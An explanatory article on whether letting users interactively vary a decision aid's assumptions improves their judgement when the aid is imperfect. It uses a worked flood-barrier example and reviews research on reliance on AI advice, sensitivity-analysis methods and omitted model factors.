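# Decision aids that let users test their assumptions: does interactive sensitivity analysis improve judgement when the aid is imperfect?

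## Decision aids, their assumptions and the people who use them

A decision aid is a system that uses data and assumptions to recommend a choice, which a person may accept or reject. Examples include a spreadsheet that ranks investments, a hospital program that proposes a drug dose, and an AI model that estimates whether a used car is overpriced. The recommendation depends on inputs and modelling choices that may be wrong.

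Sensitivity analysis means working out how an aid's recommendation changes when its assumptions change. An analyst can do this in advance and hand over the results. Some aids instead let users change an assumption themselves and see the new recommendation at once. This interactive form, called "probing" here, is appealing when the aid is imperfect because users may find the assumption that does not hold. It is still unclear whether people who probe reject more bad advice, and whether they can do so without also rejecting good advice.

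### A flood barrier

Suppose the owner of a riverside warehouse is wondering whether to buy a flood barrier. All sums are in thousands of pounds. The barrier costs 60. A flood would do 1,000 of damage, the barrier would avert 80% of that, and the aid puts the chance of a flood over the barrier's life at 10%. The aid multiplies the three figures:

0.10 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 80

The result is an expected value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, describes the general method, which is to multiply each value an outcome might take by its probability and add the results. Here the barrier has a 10% chance of saving 800 and a 90% chance of saving nothing. The expected saving is 80, which exceeds the price by 20, so the aid recommends buying the barrier.

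That recommendation rests on four numbers, including the price of the barrier, and any of them may be wrong. The aid also depends on structural choices that don't appear as numbers. It allows for at most one flood, treats every flood as equally destructive, and weighs a pound lost to flooding the same as a pound spent on the barrier. Both the numbers and the structural choices count as assumptions.

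Such advice is wrong if correct assumptions would have led to the opposite recommendation. Nine times in ten no flood comes and an owner who bought the barrier has spent 60 for nothing, but that does not make the advice bad. Suppose instead that the owner keeps much of the stock upstairs, so that a flood would actually do only 600 of damage. The expected saving is then 48, less than the price, and "buy" was the wrong recommendation even if the river floods next spring. Because the outcome alone doesn't show whether advice was right, experimenters mostly choose tasks with an answer they can check.

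### How an aid can show its uncertainty

The simplest display is a stated confidence or a range. The aid might print "buy, 75% confident", or give the expected saving as 80 with a range of 40 to 120. HM Treasury recommends giving at least a central estimate with a range around it. It illustrates the 90% confidence interval with a clinic that has a 90% chance of receiving between 100 and 140 patients on a given day. Readers can see from this display how uncertain the estimate is, but usually not which assumption makes it uncertain.

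A fixed sensitivity report goes further. The analyst varies some assumptions and shows how the result changes. HM Treasury asks officials to do this for at least the preferred option, and to calculate switching values, which are the values of assumptions at which the recommendation changes. For the barrier, the report might give the flood probability below which the owner should not buy it. But the analyst chooses what to vary. If the report varies the flood probability but not the damage, an owner with stock upstairs cannot see the effect of changing the damage figure, which is the one that matters in their case.

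With probing, the owner types 600 in place of 1,000, sees the expected saving drop to 48, and watches the recommendation turn to "do not buy". The user picks the assumption, and the user may know something about it that the analyst did not. (The user may equally know nothing about it, or stop at the first answer that pleases.)

Probing is a form of what-if analysis, an older term that also covers trying out different decisions in a model. In *PRAXA*, Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025) drew on 141 publications about such tools and found much the same methods under many names, including "scenario modelling", "sensitivity analysis" and "counterfactual analysis". The interaction always pairs a user's action with a system's response. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes a medical version in which a clinician selects laboratory tests, sets their values and sees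 how the predicted risk changes. It also warns designers about inputs that tend to change together. Heart rate often rises with blood pressure, so a clinician who raises only one may be describing a patient who is unlikely to exist.

A single aid can combine all of these displays. A program might open with a range, offer a printed table of switching values and have sliders underneath. If someone using it made a better decision, it would not be clear from that alone which of the displays had helped.

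### Describing the aid and the person

An aid's reliability is the share of its recommendations that are right. If an aid has advised a hundred warehouse owners and gave seventy-five of them the right recommendation, its reliability is 75%.

Calibration is agreement between the confidence an aid displays and how often it is right. An aid that prints "75% confident" is well calibrated if about three-quarters of those recommendations are right, and badly calibrated if only half are. The same applies to ranges, so at the clinic the count should fall between 100 and 140 on about nine days in ten. Good calibration may not help users find the wrong recommendations. An aid that is right 75% of the time and prints "75%" beside every recommendation is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot tell which quarter to reject.

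Over-reliance means accepting the aid's recommendation when it is wrong, as when the owner with stock upstairs buys the barrier. Under-reliance means rejecting the recommendation when it is right, as when another owner, whose stock is on the ground floor, distrusts the program and keeps the 60.

Researchers count these errors in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten only compared the final decision with the advice. That comparison cannot distinguish an owner who already meant to buy the barrier from one whom the aid persuaded. Another ten experiments used measures that include the person's own judgement before the advice appeared, which can separate persuasion from agreement.

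Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence. An owner shows it if they have a surveyor's letter putting the damage at 600 but buy anyway because the program's figure is 1,000. An owner without such a letter can over-rely on the aid without showing automation bias, because they have no contrary evidence. The EU's AI Act uses the term more loosely. As worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems can stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. It calls this tendency "automation bias" without mentioning contrary evidence.

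### Two questions that can have different answers

Does probing a decision aid help people tell wrong advice from right advice, and do they then make better decisions? Being able to tell the two apart seems likely to improve people's decisions, but doesn't guarantee it.

If an aid is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, users who accept every recommendation also get 90 right, but they show no ability to tell good advice from bad. Suppose that, when given sliders, they reject 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 10 of the 90 right ones. They can now tell the two apart, since they reject 60% of the bad advice and only 11% of the good, but they make 86 correct decisions, four fewer than before. When good advice is much more common than bad, rejecting even a modest share of it can cancel the benefit of catching errors.

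Showing users more of an aid's workings can improve their decisions overall while making them less likely to reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI model that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the overall recommendation. Another also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, each with a written explanation. The second group made more correct decisions than the first (66.9% against 61.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The most likely explanation is that the fuller display made people readier to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong, which improves accuracy overall when the model is usually right.

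The evidence for the fall in rejections is weak. A test across all four versions of the display found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.218), although a pooled comparison of people who did and did not see the separate verdicts found a similar drop, from 41.9% to 35.8%, that was significant (p = 0.040). There is no sign that anyone got better at spotting errors, and always agreeing with the model would have scored 75% on average, more than either group achieved. Participants could not change any assumptions, so the experiment did not test probing, but it does show how a rise in correct decisions can mislead a researcher who looks at nothing else.

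Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) put the distinction into mathematical form in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as how often a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgement. A person can lose out by having the wrong reliance level, or by having a sensible level but following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the second kind of loss discrimination loss. When they reanalysed an earlier experiment that used law-school admission test questions, they found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this caused very little loss. Far more of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so an interface that only made those people more sceptical would have addressed the smaller problem.

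The number of correct decisions is also not enough to tell which errors people make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words, most of them with help from AI outputs that were right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not detectably differ across the five versions of the task. But participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare the theme present than participants without AI help. This was also true of a group who saw a recommendation and could explore alternative interpretations interactively, which was the closest the experiment came to probing. A group who explored the evidence without seeing a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people working alone.

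A shift of that kind matters wherever the two errors differ in cost. In the flood case, buying the barrier when the damage would be 600 wastes 12 in expectation (60 less 48), and refusing it when the damage would be 1,000 forgoes 20, so two owners who are wrong equally often could lose quite different amounts.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Given an aid's formula, mathematics can be used to work out which changes in the assumptions would overturn the recommendation, and decision theory to work out the most anyone could gain by second-guessing the aid. That gain is sometimes very small. Guo and colleagues calculated it for an experiment in which people used AI advice to sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have done only marginally better than by following it every time, so no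 choice of display could have produced a large gain over the AI alone. Theory cannot show which assumptions real people will change, whether they will believe the new result, or when they will stop. It also takes the model's structure as given, so an aid whose model leaves out something important can pass every test that its own formula allows.

Controlled experiments can show how people behave with an aid. The experimenter knows the right answers, sets how often the aid errs, and randomly assigns the sliders to some participants and not others, so a difference between the groups has a clear cause. To answer the first of the two questions, though, the experimenter has to record responses to good and bad advice separately, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that some researchers check only whether people with the AI do better than people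 without it. The choice of participants is also a concern, because in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed they were lay people or crowd workers. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI. The car-price experiment excluded professional dealers, took a median of 17 minutes and paid everyone the same fee. It's hard to say how far such results apply to an owner with £60,000 at stake and a warehouse they have known for years.

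Studies of aids in real use observe experienced users making decisions with real money, and they can show whether people use the sliders without being asked, which laboratory tasks tend to hide. But it is hard to tell whether a decision was right. Nobody finds out what would have happened if an owner had decided the other way, and one dry decade is little evidence of whether the chance of a flood was 10% or 5%. It is also hard to tell whether the sliders affected the decision. People who choose to test their assumptions may be more careful than others, or may already doubt the advice, so they might have decided differently from others even without the sliders. Users' own accounts don't resolve these problems. One expert quoted in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* describes adjusting the type and dosage of blood-pressure drugs to see the predicted effect on a patient.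 This is good evidence that clinicians can see a use for such a tool, but it doesn't show whether they would prescribe any better with it.

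## What a sensitivity analysis can and cannot reveal

A recommendation is robust if it stays the same throughout the plausible range of its assumptions, and fragile otherwise. Whether a sensitivity analysis detects fragility depends on how much of that range it searches, which varies considerably among the common methods.

### Switching values

The flood-barrier aid recommends buying whenever

chance of a flood × share of damage averted × damage > 60

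A user finds an input's switching value, the value at which the advice changes, by holding the other two inputs at the aid's figures and solving for the third. The switching value is 60 ÷ (0.80 × 1,000), or 7.5%, for the flood chance, 60 ÷ (0.10 × 1,000), or 60%, for the share averted, and 60 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80), or 750, for the damage.

All three switching values are a quarter below the aid's own figures, because the saving is calculated by multiplying the inputs and has to fall by a quarter (from 80 to 60). So the distance to the switching value doesn't show which assumption is weakest here. The owner has to judge how plausible each switching value is. A stocktake would show whether a flood could do 750 of damage, but few owners could say with any confidence whether their flood chance is 7.5% or 10%.

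A switching value spares users from estimating a quantity precisely, because they need only judge whether it is above or below that value. An owner with stock upstairs needn't know that the damage would be 600, only that it would be less than 750. HM Treasury suggests using the same method for benefits that nobody can price. If a barrier costs 60 and is expected to save only 48, the owner can ask whether the peace of mind it brings is worth at least 12.

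But each switching value is correct only while the other inputs stay the same. If the damage is 800, the switching value for the flood chance rises from 7.5% to about 9.4%, and a printed table that gives 7.5% is misleading. An interactive aid can avoid this by recalculating the table after every change.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a flood could be from 8% to 12%, the share of damage averted from 65% to 95%, and the damage from 800 to 1,200. Analysts usually move one input at a time to each end of its range and hold the others fixed.

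| Assumption | Aid's figure | Switching value | Range tried | Saving at each end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a flood | 10% | 7.5% | 8% to 12% | 64 and 96 |
| Share of damage averted | 80% | 60% | 65% to 95% | 65 and 95 |
| Damage | 1,000 | 750 | 800 to 1,200 | 64 and 96 |

A tornado diagram shows each row as a horizontal bar from the lower saving to the higher, with the longest bars at the top. Here all three bars lie to the right of 60, so the advice is "buy" every time and looks robust.

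The review *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) calls this the simplest and most common way to conduct a sensitivity analysis. It also points out that a tornado diagram cannot detect a nonlinear relationship, because it uses only two values for each input. A spider diagram plots the result at more than two values, so it can show curves. The choice of diagram makes no difference for the barrier, because the saving is proportional to each input, but it would matter for a drug that helps at moderate doses and harms at high ones.

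*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) gives several understandable reasons why varying one input at a time is popular. If only one input has moved, any change in the result must come from that input. Modellers also tend to trust their central figures and dislike straying far from them, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs move at once. A less creditable reason is that accounting for all the uncertainty may produce an embarrassingly wide range of results.

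Whether advice counts as fragile also depends heavily on who sets the ranges. Had the analyst allowed the flood chance to fall to 7%, the saving would have dropped to 56 and the same advice would have counted as fragile. Saltelli and colleagues describe sensitivity auditing, which requires the analyst to check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainty in the inputs. If someone selling flood barriers presents a chart with three reassuring bars, the user has good reason to ask how the 8% limit was chosen.

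### Changing several assumptions together

Now set the flood chance to 8% and the share averted to 65%, leaving the damage at 1,000:

0.08 × 0.65 × 1,000 = 52

The advice reverses, even though both figures lie inside the ranges the analyst has just tested. The same happens with any two of the three inputs at their low ends. The saving ranges from 41.6 with all three inputs low to 136.8 with all three high. If every value in each range is equally likely and the inputs vary independently, about 9% of combinations give a saving below 60.

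It is easy to see why the separate tests missed this. With two inputs, the possible combinations fill a square, and one-at-a-time testing explores only a cross through its middle. The corners, where both inputs are extreme, stay empty. Saltelli and Annoni turned this into a geometric argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Scale every input so that its range has length 1, and the combinations of d inputs fill a cube in d dimensions. Every point that a one-at-a-time test can reach lies inside the ball that just touches the faces of that cube, and the ball's share of the cube's volume is

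π^(d/2) ÷ (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 0.785 for two inputs, 0.524 for three and 0.0025 for ten. With ten uncertain assumptions, then, one-at-a-time testing leaves more than 99.7% of the combinations outside the ball, and even inside it the tests only follow ten straight lines. Counting gives the same picture. If each slider has five settings, ten sliders allow 9,765,625 combinations, of which one-at-a-time testing tries 41.

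This argument is right about coverage, but leaving combinations untested doesn't necessarily lead to error. In the flood case, the saving always rises when an input rises, so a single test with all three inputs at their lowest shows whether any combination reverses the advice. Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for models proven to be linear, where the separate effects add up. The effects in the barrier model nearly do. Lowering the flood chance reduces the saving by 16 and lowering the share averted reduces it by 15, which suggests a saving of 49 when both are lowered, against the true 52. A user could have spotted the danger by adding up two bars of the tornado diagram, though nothing in the diagram prompts anyone to do so. The geometric argument is strongest for a large model with interactions, where nobody can say in advance which combination of extreme values is the bad one, and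 ten inputs have 1,024 such combinations.

Users can test combinations of assumptions with sliders if each slider stays where they left it while they move another. If the aid resets every slider after each trial, they can test only one assumption at a time, as in a tornado diagram.

#### Global analysis

Global methods vary all inputs at once across their whole ranges. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) write in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that a local analysis gives insight only into one specified location in the space of inputs. The usual global tool is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. HM Treasury suggests simple what-if questions for cheap, low-risk proposals and reserves Monte Carlo analysis for costly, risky ones.

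Variance-based analysis then divides the spread of the results among the inputs. Variance is a measure of spread, and the basic index for an input X and a result Y is

V(E(Y | X)) ÷ V(Y)

The top line measures how much the average result varies as X changes, where each average is taken over all the other inputs with X held fixed. An index of 0.7 means that learning X would remove 70% of the variance in the result, on average. For the barrier, using the same ranges and again assuming that all values are equally likely, the flood chance and the damage each account for about 34% of the variance and the share averted for about 30%. The last 1% or so comes from interactions, where changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

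These figures would help somebody who wanted a narrower forecast. They are less useful to an owner deciding whether to buy the barrier, because they don't depend on its price. If the barrier cost 20, "buy" would be right for every combination in the ranges, but the indices would be the same. Saltelli and colleagues use "uncertainty analysis" for finding how uncertain a result is, and "sensitivity analysis" for finding which inputs cause that uncertainty. On that usage, an owner checking whether "buy" remains right across the ranges is mostly doing uncertainty analysis, although Saltelli and colleagues note that economists commonly call this sensitivity analysis too.

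#### Intervals that the user can move

In an interval method, the user enters a lower and an upper bound for each input, and the method calculates the lowest and highest results that any combination of values within those bounds could give. It needs no probabilities. *Using Intervals for Global Sensitivity and Worst Case Analyses* (Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Lindstedt, 2004) describes a program, WINPRE, that recalculates these limits as soon as the user moves a bound. The user can therefore probe the result by changing a whole range instead of a single figure.

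For the barrier, the program would start with savings between 41.6 and 136.8. If a stocktake then establishes that the damage would be 1,000, the interval narrows to between 52 and 114, which still includes 60. If the manufacturer also guarantees that the barrier averts at least 76% of the damage, the lower limit rises to 60.8 and "buy" holds for every remaining combination. The owner has learned which facts would be enough to settle the decision, which a tornado diagram can't show.

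One option can be better across the whole range of an assumption even when the two options' intervals overlap. If the share averted stays at 80% and the damage at 1,000, and only the flood chance varies, between 8% and 12%, the expected loss without the barrier is between 80 and 120. With the barrier, the loss plus the price is between 76 and 84. These intervals overlap, but the flood chance is the same for both options, and the barrier is cheaper at every chance in the range. Mustajoki and colleagues call this pairwise dominance, and their program tests for it separately.

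Their main example shows how much joint variation can matter. At a training exercise on a hypothetical nuclear accident, safety authorities and experts on radiation, farming and the dairy industry compared ways of protecting the milk supply. Supplying cattle with clean fodder throughout scored best, at 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the analysts let each ratio between two importance weights halve or double to allow for error, clean fodder still beat every alternative. When they instead fixed the weights and let the participants' ratings of social and psychological effects vary by 10% of the scale, it beat all but one. When they varied the weights and ratings together, they could rule out only one option, doing nothing.

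Even so, clean fodder had the highest lower limit and the highest upper limit of any option, so it remained a sensible choice. Advice can still be good when the recommended option is no longer the best in every combination. A worst-case method gives very unlikely combinations the same weight as likely ones, and if users set wide bounds to be safe, it may fail to distinguish between any of the options.

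### Which uncertainties are worth resolving

A flip in the recommendation may cost a great deal or almost nothing. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, argued that the older measures look only at how likely the decision is to change and can therefore dramatically overstate how sensitive a problem is. They proposed measuring sensitivity by what it would be worth to know an input exactly before deciding:

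EVPI(X) = E[best expected payoff once X is known] − best expected payoff now

Suppose the flood chance is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The average is still 10%, so an owner who knows no more than this buys the barrier and gains £20,000 in expectation. An owner who could learn the true figure first would buy at 15%, for an expected gain of £60,000 (a saving of £120,000, less the price). At 5% they would refuse and gain nothing, because the barrier would save only £40,000, which is less than its price. Their average gain is £30,000, which is £10,000 more than without the information, so an owner should pay a hydrologist up to £10,000 for a perfect answer and less for an imperfect one.

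Multiplying the probability that the decision changes (one half) by the average loss avoided when it does (20) gives the same figure. If the two possible flood chances are instead 7.4% and 12.6%, the decision still changes half the time, but at 7.4% the barrier saves 59.2, so buying it wastes only 0.8. Knowing the flood chance is then worth 0.4, or £400. Judged only by the probability that the decision changes, the two cases would be equally sensitive.

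In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999), Felli and Hazen applied the measure to a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option, surgery followed by radiation, offered 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had tested how close each input was to its switching value and judged the choice sensitive to five inputs. Felli and Hazen assigned probability distributions to the inputs and found that perfect knowledge of any one of those five was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The input most worth knowing, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, was not among the five. Knowing every input would have been worth about 6 weeks.

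They concluded that conventional analyses typically overstate sensitivity, which seems to contradict the complaint that one-at-a-time tests miss most of what could go wrong. The barrier example shows how both can be true. With the analyst's original ranges, the value of knowing any one of the three inputs is zero, because no single input can flip the advice while the others stay at their averages. Knowing all three is worth something because about 9% of combinations do flip the advice, but it is worth only about 0.45, or £450, because most of those flips happen close to the switching point. The separate tests did miss real errors, but those errors cost little on average.

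Because the measure is expressed in pounds or weeks of life, it can help a user decide when to stop probing. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) make this case for it in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*. Switzerland had to choose among three possible sites for burying nuclear waste, and one criterion was the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some uncertain factors might change that probability a great deal without changing which site is best, while others with smaller effects might change the choice, and research money should go to those.

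Straub and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty that people could reduce from irreducible randomness. An owner who knew whether the river would flood could avoid wasting 60 in the nine cases out of ten when it doesn't, so that knowledge would be worth 54. It would be by far the most valuable information in the problem, but no one can supply it. Straub and colleagues therefore suggest averaging over such randomness first and calculating the value of information only for what people could in principle learn, such as the true long-run flood chance.

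However, the method needs probabilities for the inputs, and these are assumptions too. If the user assumes the flood chance is 8% or 12% instead of 5% or 15%, the value of knowing it falls from 10 to zero.

### The factor that no setting can vary

So far the formula has been right and only its numbers have been in doubt. Suppose now that 40% of the floods at this warehouse come up through the ground, where the barrier is useless. The aid has no entry for this. The true expected saving is

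0.60 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 48

which is less than the price, so the owner shouldn't buy. Groundwater is an omitted factor, meaning something that matters to the decision but is absent from the aid's model.

When the one-at-a-time tests are repeated, the aid still gives savings between 64 and 96, so it recommends buying every time. The true savings at those settings are three-fifths of the figures on the screen, or between 38.4 and 57.6. These are all below 60, so the advice is wrong at the centre and at both ends of all three bars. A user who worked through the whole tornado diagram would see six results that appeared to support a bad decision.

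The joint methods don't solve this. They find a small minority of combinations where the advice flips, but for reasons unrelated to groundwater. A variance-based index can't assign any variance to an input that isn't in the model. The value of information doesn't help either, because the £450 for perfect knowledge of all three inputs is calculated with the wrong model. Buying the barrier at this site wastes an expected £12,000. Any aid that treats an uncertain quantity as certain has the same defect, such as a flight planner that assumes the weather forecast is correct.

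An owner who knows about the groundwater can still get the right advice by entering 48% instead of 80% as the share of damage the barrier averts, because the groundwater reduces the saving by the same amount as that change. Switching values may help the owner think of this. An owner who is told that the advice fails if the barrier averts less than 60% may ask how that could happen, and one who has seen water seep through the cellar floor might think of groundwater. This counts in favour of probing, but it works only if the omitted factor acts through an input the aid already has, the user interprets that input broadly enough, and the user knows about the factor. A user who takes "share averted" to mean the manufacturer's test result will leave it at 80%.

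Users can't make up for a missing option by adjusting the sliders. If the owner could move stock upstairs for 15 and cut the damage from 1,000 to 600, the expected loss would fall by 40, for a net gain of 25. That is more than the barrier's net gain of 20, even if there is no groundwater. An aid that compares only "buy" and "do not buy" can't recommend moving the stock at any slider setting.

Sensitivity analysis can still expose some faults in a model. Saltelli and colleagues observe that analysts rarely run a global analysis without finding errors in the model, and an unexpectedly strong effect from an input that should be irrelevant may point to a coding or conceptual mistake. For example, if an owner sets the damage to zero and the aid still recommends a barrier, the aid is faulty. The groundwater omission produces no such sign, because the aid's results look sensible at every setting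 and are wrong only for this warehouse.

### Inputs, structure and values

Owners can respond to different kinds of uncertainty in different ways. Input uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, such as whether the flood chance is 8% or 10%. Evidence can reduce it, and the methods above address it directly.

Uncertainty about structure concerns the formula itself, including which factors and options it contains. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, illustrate the difference with a small medical model that links cancer, brain tumours, blood calcium, headaches and coma. Arrows between these variables represent direct influences, and eleven probabilities set the strength of those influences. The analysis varies the probabilities within plausible intervals (0.75 to 0.85 for one of them) so that experts can spend their time refining the probabilities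 that matter most, but it doesn't change the arrows. No arrow runs directly from metastatic cancer to coma, so if the cancer did influence coma directly, varying the eleven probabilities wouldn't reveal it.

Coupé and colleagues concentrated on the probabilities because, in their experience, these are much harder to get than the model's structure. They found it quite practicable to build the structure with experts, and the result tends to be robust because experts can state what causes what in a form they find comfortable. This is a fair argument for a well-studied disease, and it suggests that omitted factors may be less common in some fields than in others. The argument is weaker for an aid built for warehouses in general and used at one particular site. Saltelli and colleagues are also less optimistic, noting that different teams given the same data can build altogether different models.

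Uncertainty about values concerns what the user wants. The aid weighs all pounds equally, but an owner who would go bankrupt after an uninsured loss may reasonably give flood damage more weight. If each pound of damage counts as much as £1.25 spent in advance, a saving of 48 is worth the full price of 60. So two owners could agree on every fact about the groundwater and rightly make different decisions. In the milk exercise, the weights on health, reassurance and cost were matters of value, whereas the number of cancers each option would prevent was a question of fact.

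Sliders for facts and sliders for values look the same on a screen, but neither a hydrologist's expertise nor moving the slider can settle how much bankruptcy matters to an owner. A sensitivity analysis can at most show whether disagreement about this affects the choice.

### Partial remedies for a wrong model

One remedy is to treat each modelling choice as an input with a few possible settings and calculate the result for every combination, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) describes DECIDE, a framework that measures how much a choice matters by comparing versions of an analysis that differ only in that choice.

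Two such choices for the barrier are whether 40% of floods come through the ground and whether the warehouse might flood more than once. If allowing for repeat floods raises the expected number of floods from 0.10 to 0.13, the four possible models give savings of 80 (neither), 48 (groundwater only), 104 (repeat floods only) and 62.4 (both). The recommendation is "do not buy" only in the model with groundwater and a single flood. Including groundwater therefore changes the recommendation only when the model assumes a single flood, which no setting of the original sliders could have shown.

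Three of the four models favour buying, but this doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that buying is right, because the count depends on which variants somebody thought to include. Rival models are more useful when they have probabilities attached. If the owner thinks the original model and the groundwater model (with a single flood in both) are equally likely, the expected saving is 64 and the advice is still to buy, but a survey that settled which model is right would be worth up to 6 (£6,000), compared with £450 for knowing all three of the original inputs. A rival model that nobody has thought of still gets no weight, and four models built by the same team may all leave out the option of moving the stock.

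Another remedy is to let users alter the structure, for instance by adding a line for "share of floods that come over the bank" or entering an option of their own. Users can then include local knowledge without forcing it into an input that means something else. They still need to have that knowledge, and changing the structure can introduce new errors. An owner who has already lowered the share averted to 48% because of groundwater, and who then enters 60% on the new line, counts the same problem twice and gets a saving of 28.8. Each added line also increases the number of combinations that somebody has to search.

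The last remedy is a discrepancy term, an allowance for the gap between the model's result and the truth:

true saving = 80 + discrepancy

The owner can test the advice to buy without knowing what causes the discrepancy. The advice holds as long as the discrepancy is above −20, so the owner can ask whether the model might be off by that much for any reason. At the site with groundwater, the discrepancy is −32, so the advice does not hold there.

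Choosing the size of the allowance for the model's error is difficult. The natural guide is the record of how the aid's past predictions turned out, but for rare events such as floods that record contains few cases. Even a good record gives only an average error. If one warehouse in ten has the groundwater problem and the model is otherwise accurate, the average discrepancy is only −3.2. Correcting for it lowers the saving to 76.8, so the aid still recommends buying to all ten owners, including the one for whom this is wrong. An allowance wide enough to cover that owner's case would make the recommendation fragile for all ten, and it would not help any of them tell whether their warehouse had the problem.

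## When probing should improve a decision: the arguments and a simple model

An owner who has seen water come up through the cellar floor knows something that no allowance for model error can supply. Much of the argument for probing is that it lets people use this kind of knowledge. The argument against it is that people may also move the sliders in ways that make their decisions worse.

### Why probing might help

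Users often know something about their own case that is missing from the aid's data. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it when they recognise a snowy scene. These photographers may need only a way to switch it off, because they already know what to do instead. But an owner who knows that a flood would do 600 of damage doesn't yet know whether to buy the barrier, because that also depends on three other numbers, which the aid can combine with the damage figure.

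Probing can also show that correcting a mistaken assumption wouldn't change the recommendation. Fok and Weld warn that people may reject good advice because its explanation contains a flaw. An owner who reads in a fixed explanation that the aid assumed damage of 1,000, and who knows the figure is 900, might dismiss the recommendation. If they can enter 900 themselves, they will see the saving fall only to 72, which still favours buying.

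Correcting a single assumption can make the advice worse, though, if two errors had been cancelling out. Suppose the damage would be 600 but the true flood chance is 15%. The true saving is 0.15 × 0.80 × 600 = 72, so the aid's advice to buy is right by luck. An owner who corrects only the damage calculates a saving of 48 and wrongly decides not to buy. If the errors in the inputs are unrelated and not biased in one direction, correcting one of them still improves the estimate on average. We can be less confident of this improvement if the aid's designers adjusted its inputs until the results matched past outcomes, because the adjustment may have left errors that offset each other.

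Users who probe may also learn where the advice is weak, and so what to investigate before deciding. How much this helps depends on whether they can check the weak point. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the recommendation. In their main example, if an AI only reports that a maze has a route from entrance to exit, people must solve the maze themselves or trust the answer. If it draws the route, they can trace it quickly.

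Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 comparisons from published experiments. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the recommendation and a confidence score. The evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. Two of the five successes with verifiable explanations used interactive ones, which is mildly encouraging for probing.

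Sliders show an owner what follows from an assumption, but not whether the assumption is true, so they don't let the owner verify "buy" in the way that a drawn route lets someone verify an answer about a maze. They can point the owner to a switching value, the value at which the advice changes, which is sometimes easier to check than the advice itself. But even if a plausible setting reverses the advice, the advice may still be right.

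### How probing could make decisions worse

People may mistake effort for accuracy. An owner who spends an hour moving sliders may feel surer of the decision without having learned anything about the river. Psychologists call an unduly high expectation of success an illusion of control, and researchers have looked for it among people who use what-if tools to plan production. Sometimes the extra confidence is justified, as when the owner finds that no plausible damage figure changes the advice. Extra confidence does harm only if it changes what the owner does, for example by persuading them to skip the stocktake or overrule the aid on a hunch.

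Users can also keep adjusting assumptions until they get the answer they want. An owner who would rather not spend 60 can lower each of the three inputs by a tenth, to 9%, 72% and 900. None of these looks unreasonable, but the saving falls to 58.3 and the recommendation becomes "do not buy". Fok and Weld describe something similar with fixed explanations, where people may take one that matches their intuitions as confirmation and explain away one that doesn't. An owner determined not to buy can ignore any aid, and a record of the changes would let a business partner see that the owner had lowered all three inputs and ask why. Without such a record, the sliders probably make things worse, because the owner now has a calculation that appears to support the decision.

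The settings on the screen also influence which assumptions people question. An owner who sees three sliders may assume that only three things could be wrong, and stop after trying them without thinking of groundwater, which none of them can test. Designers could add an open question about what makes the site unusual. Hiding the sliders wouldn't help, because people question a recommendation even less when it appears alone.

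Probing also takes time. Fok and Weld note that interactive explanations often demand more time and effort than fixed ones, and can reinforce people's biases as a result. An owner could easily spend more on checking the barrier's three inputs than the £450 that knowing them is worth. A user who knows this can stop early. But people also save effort when they shouldn't, and some experiments on accepting wrong advice vary how much effort checking takes to see how much this matters.

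There is little direct evidence on how these arguments balance out. Raees and Papangelis list people's ability to change or contest an AI's assistance among the topics that research on reliance has neglected. We can at least calculate how well probing would have to work to improve a decision.

### A model with a hundred decisions

In a simple model, a user faces 100 decisions with two options each, so rejecting wrong advice always means making the right choice. The aid is right in 80 of them. The user probes every recommendation and marks 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 16 of the 80 right ones as fragile.

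| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| Fragile | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

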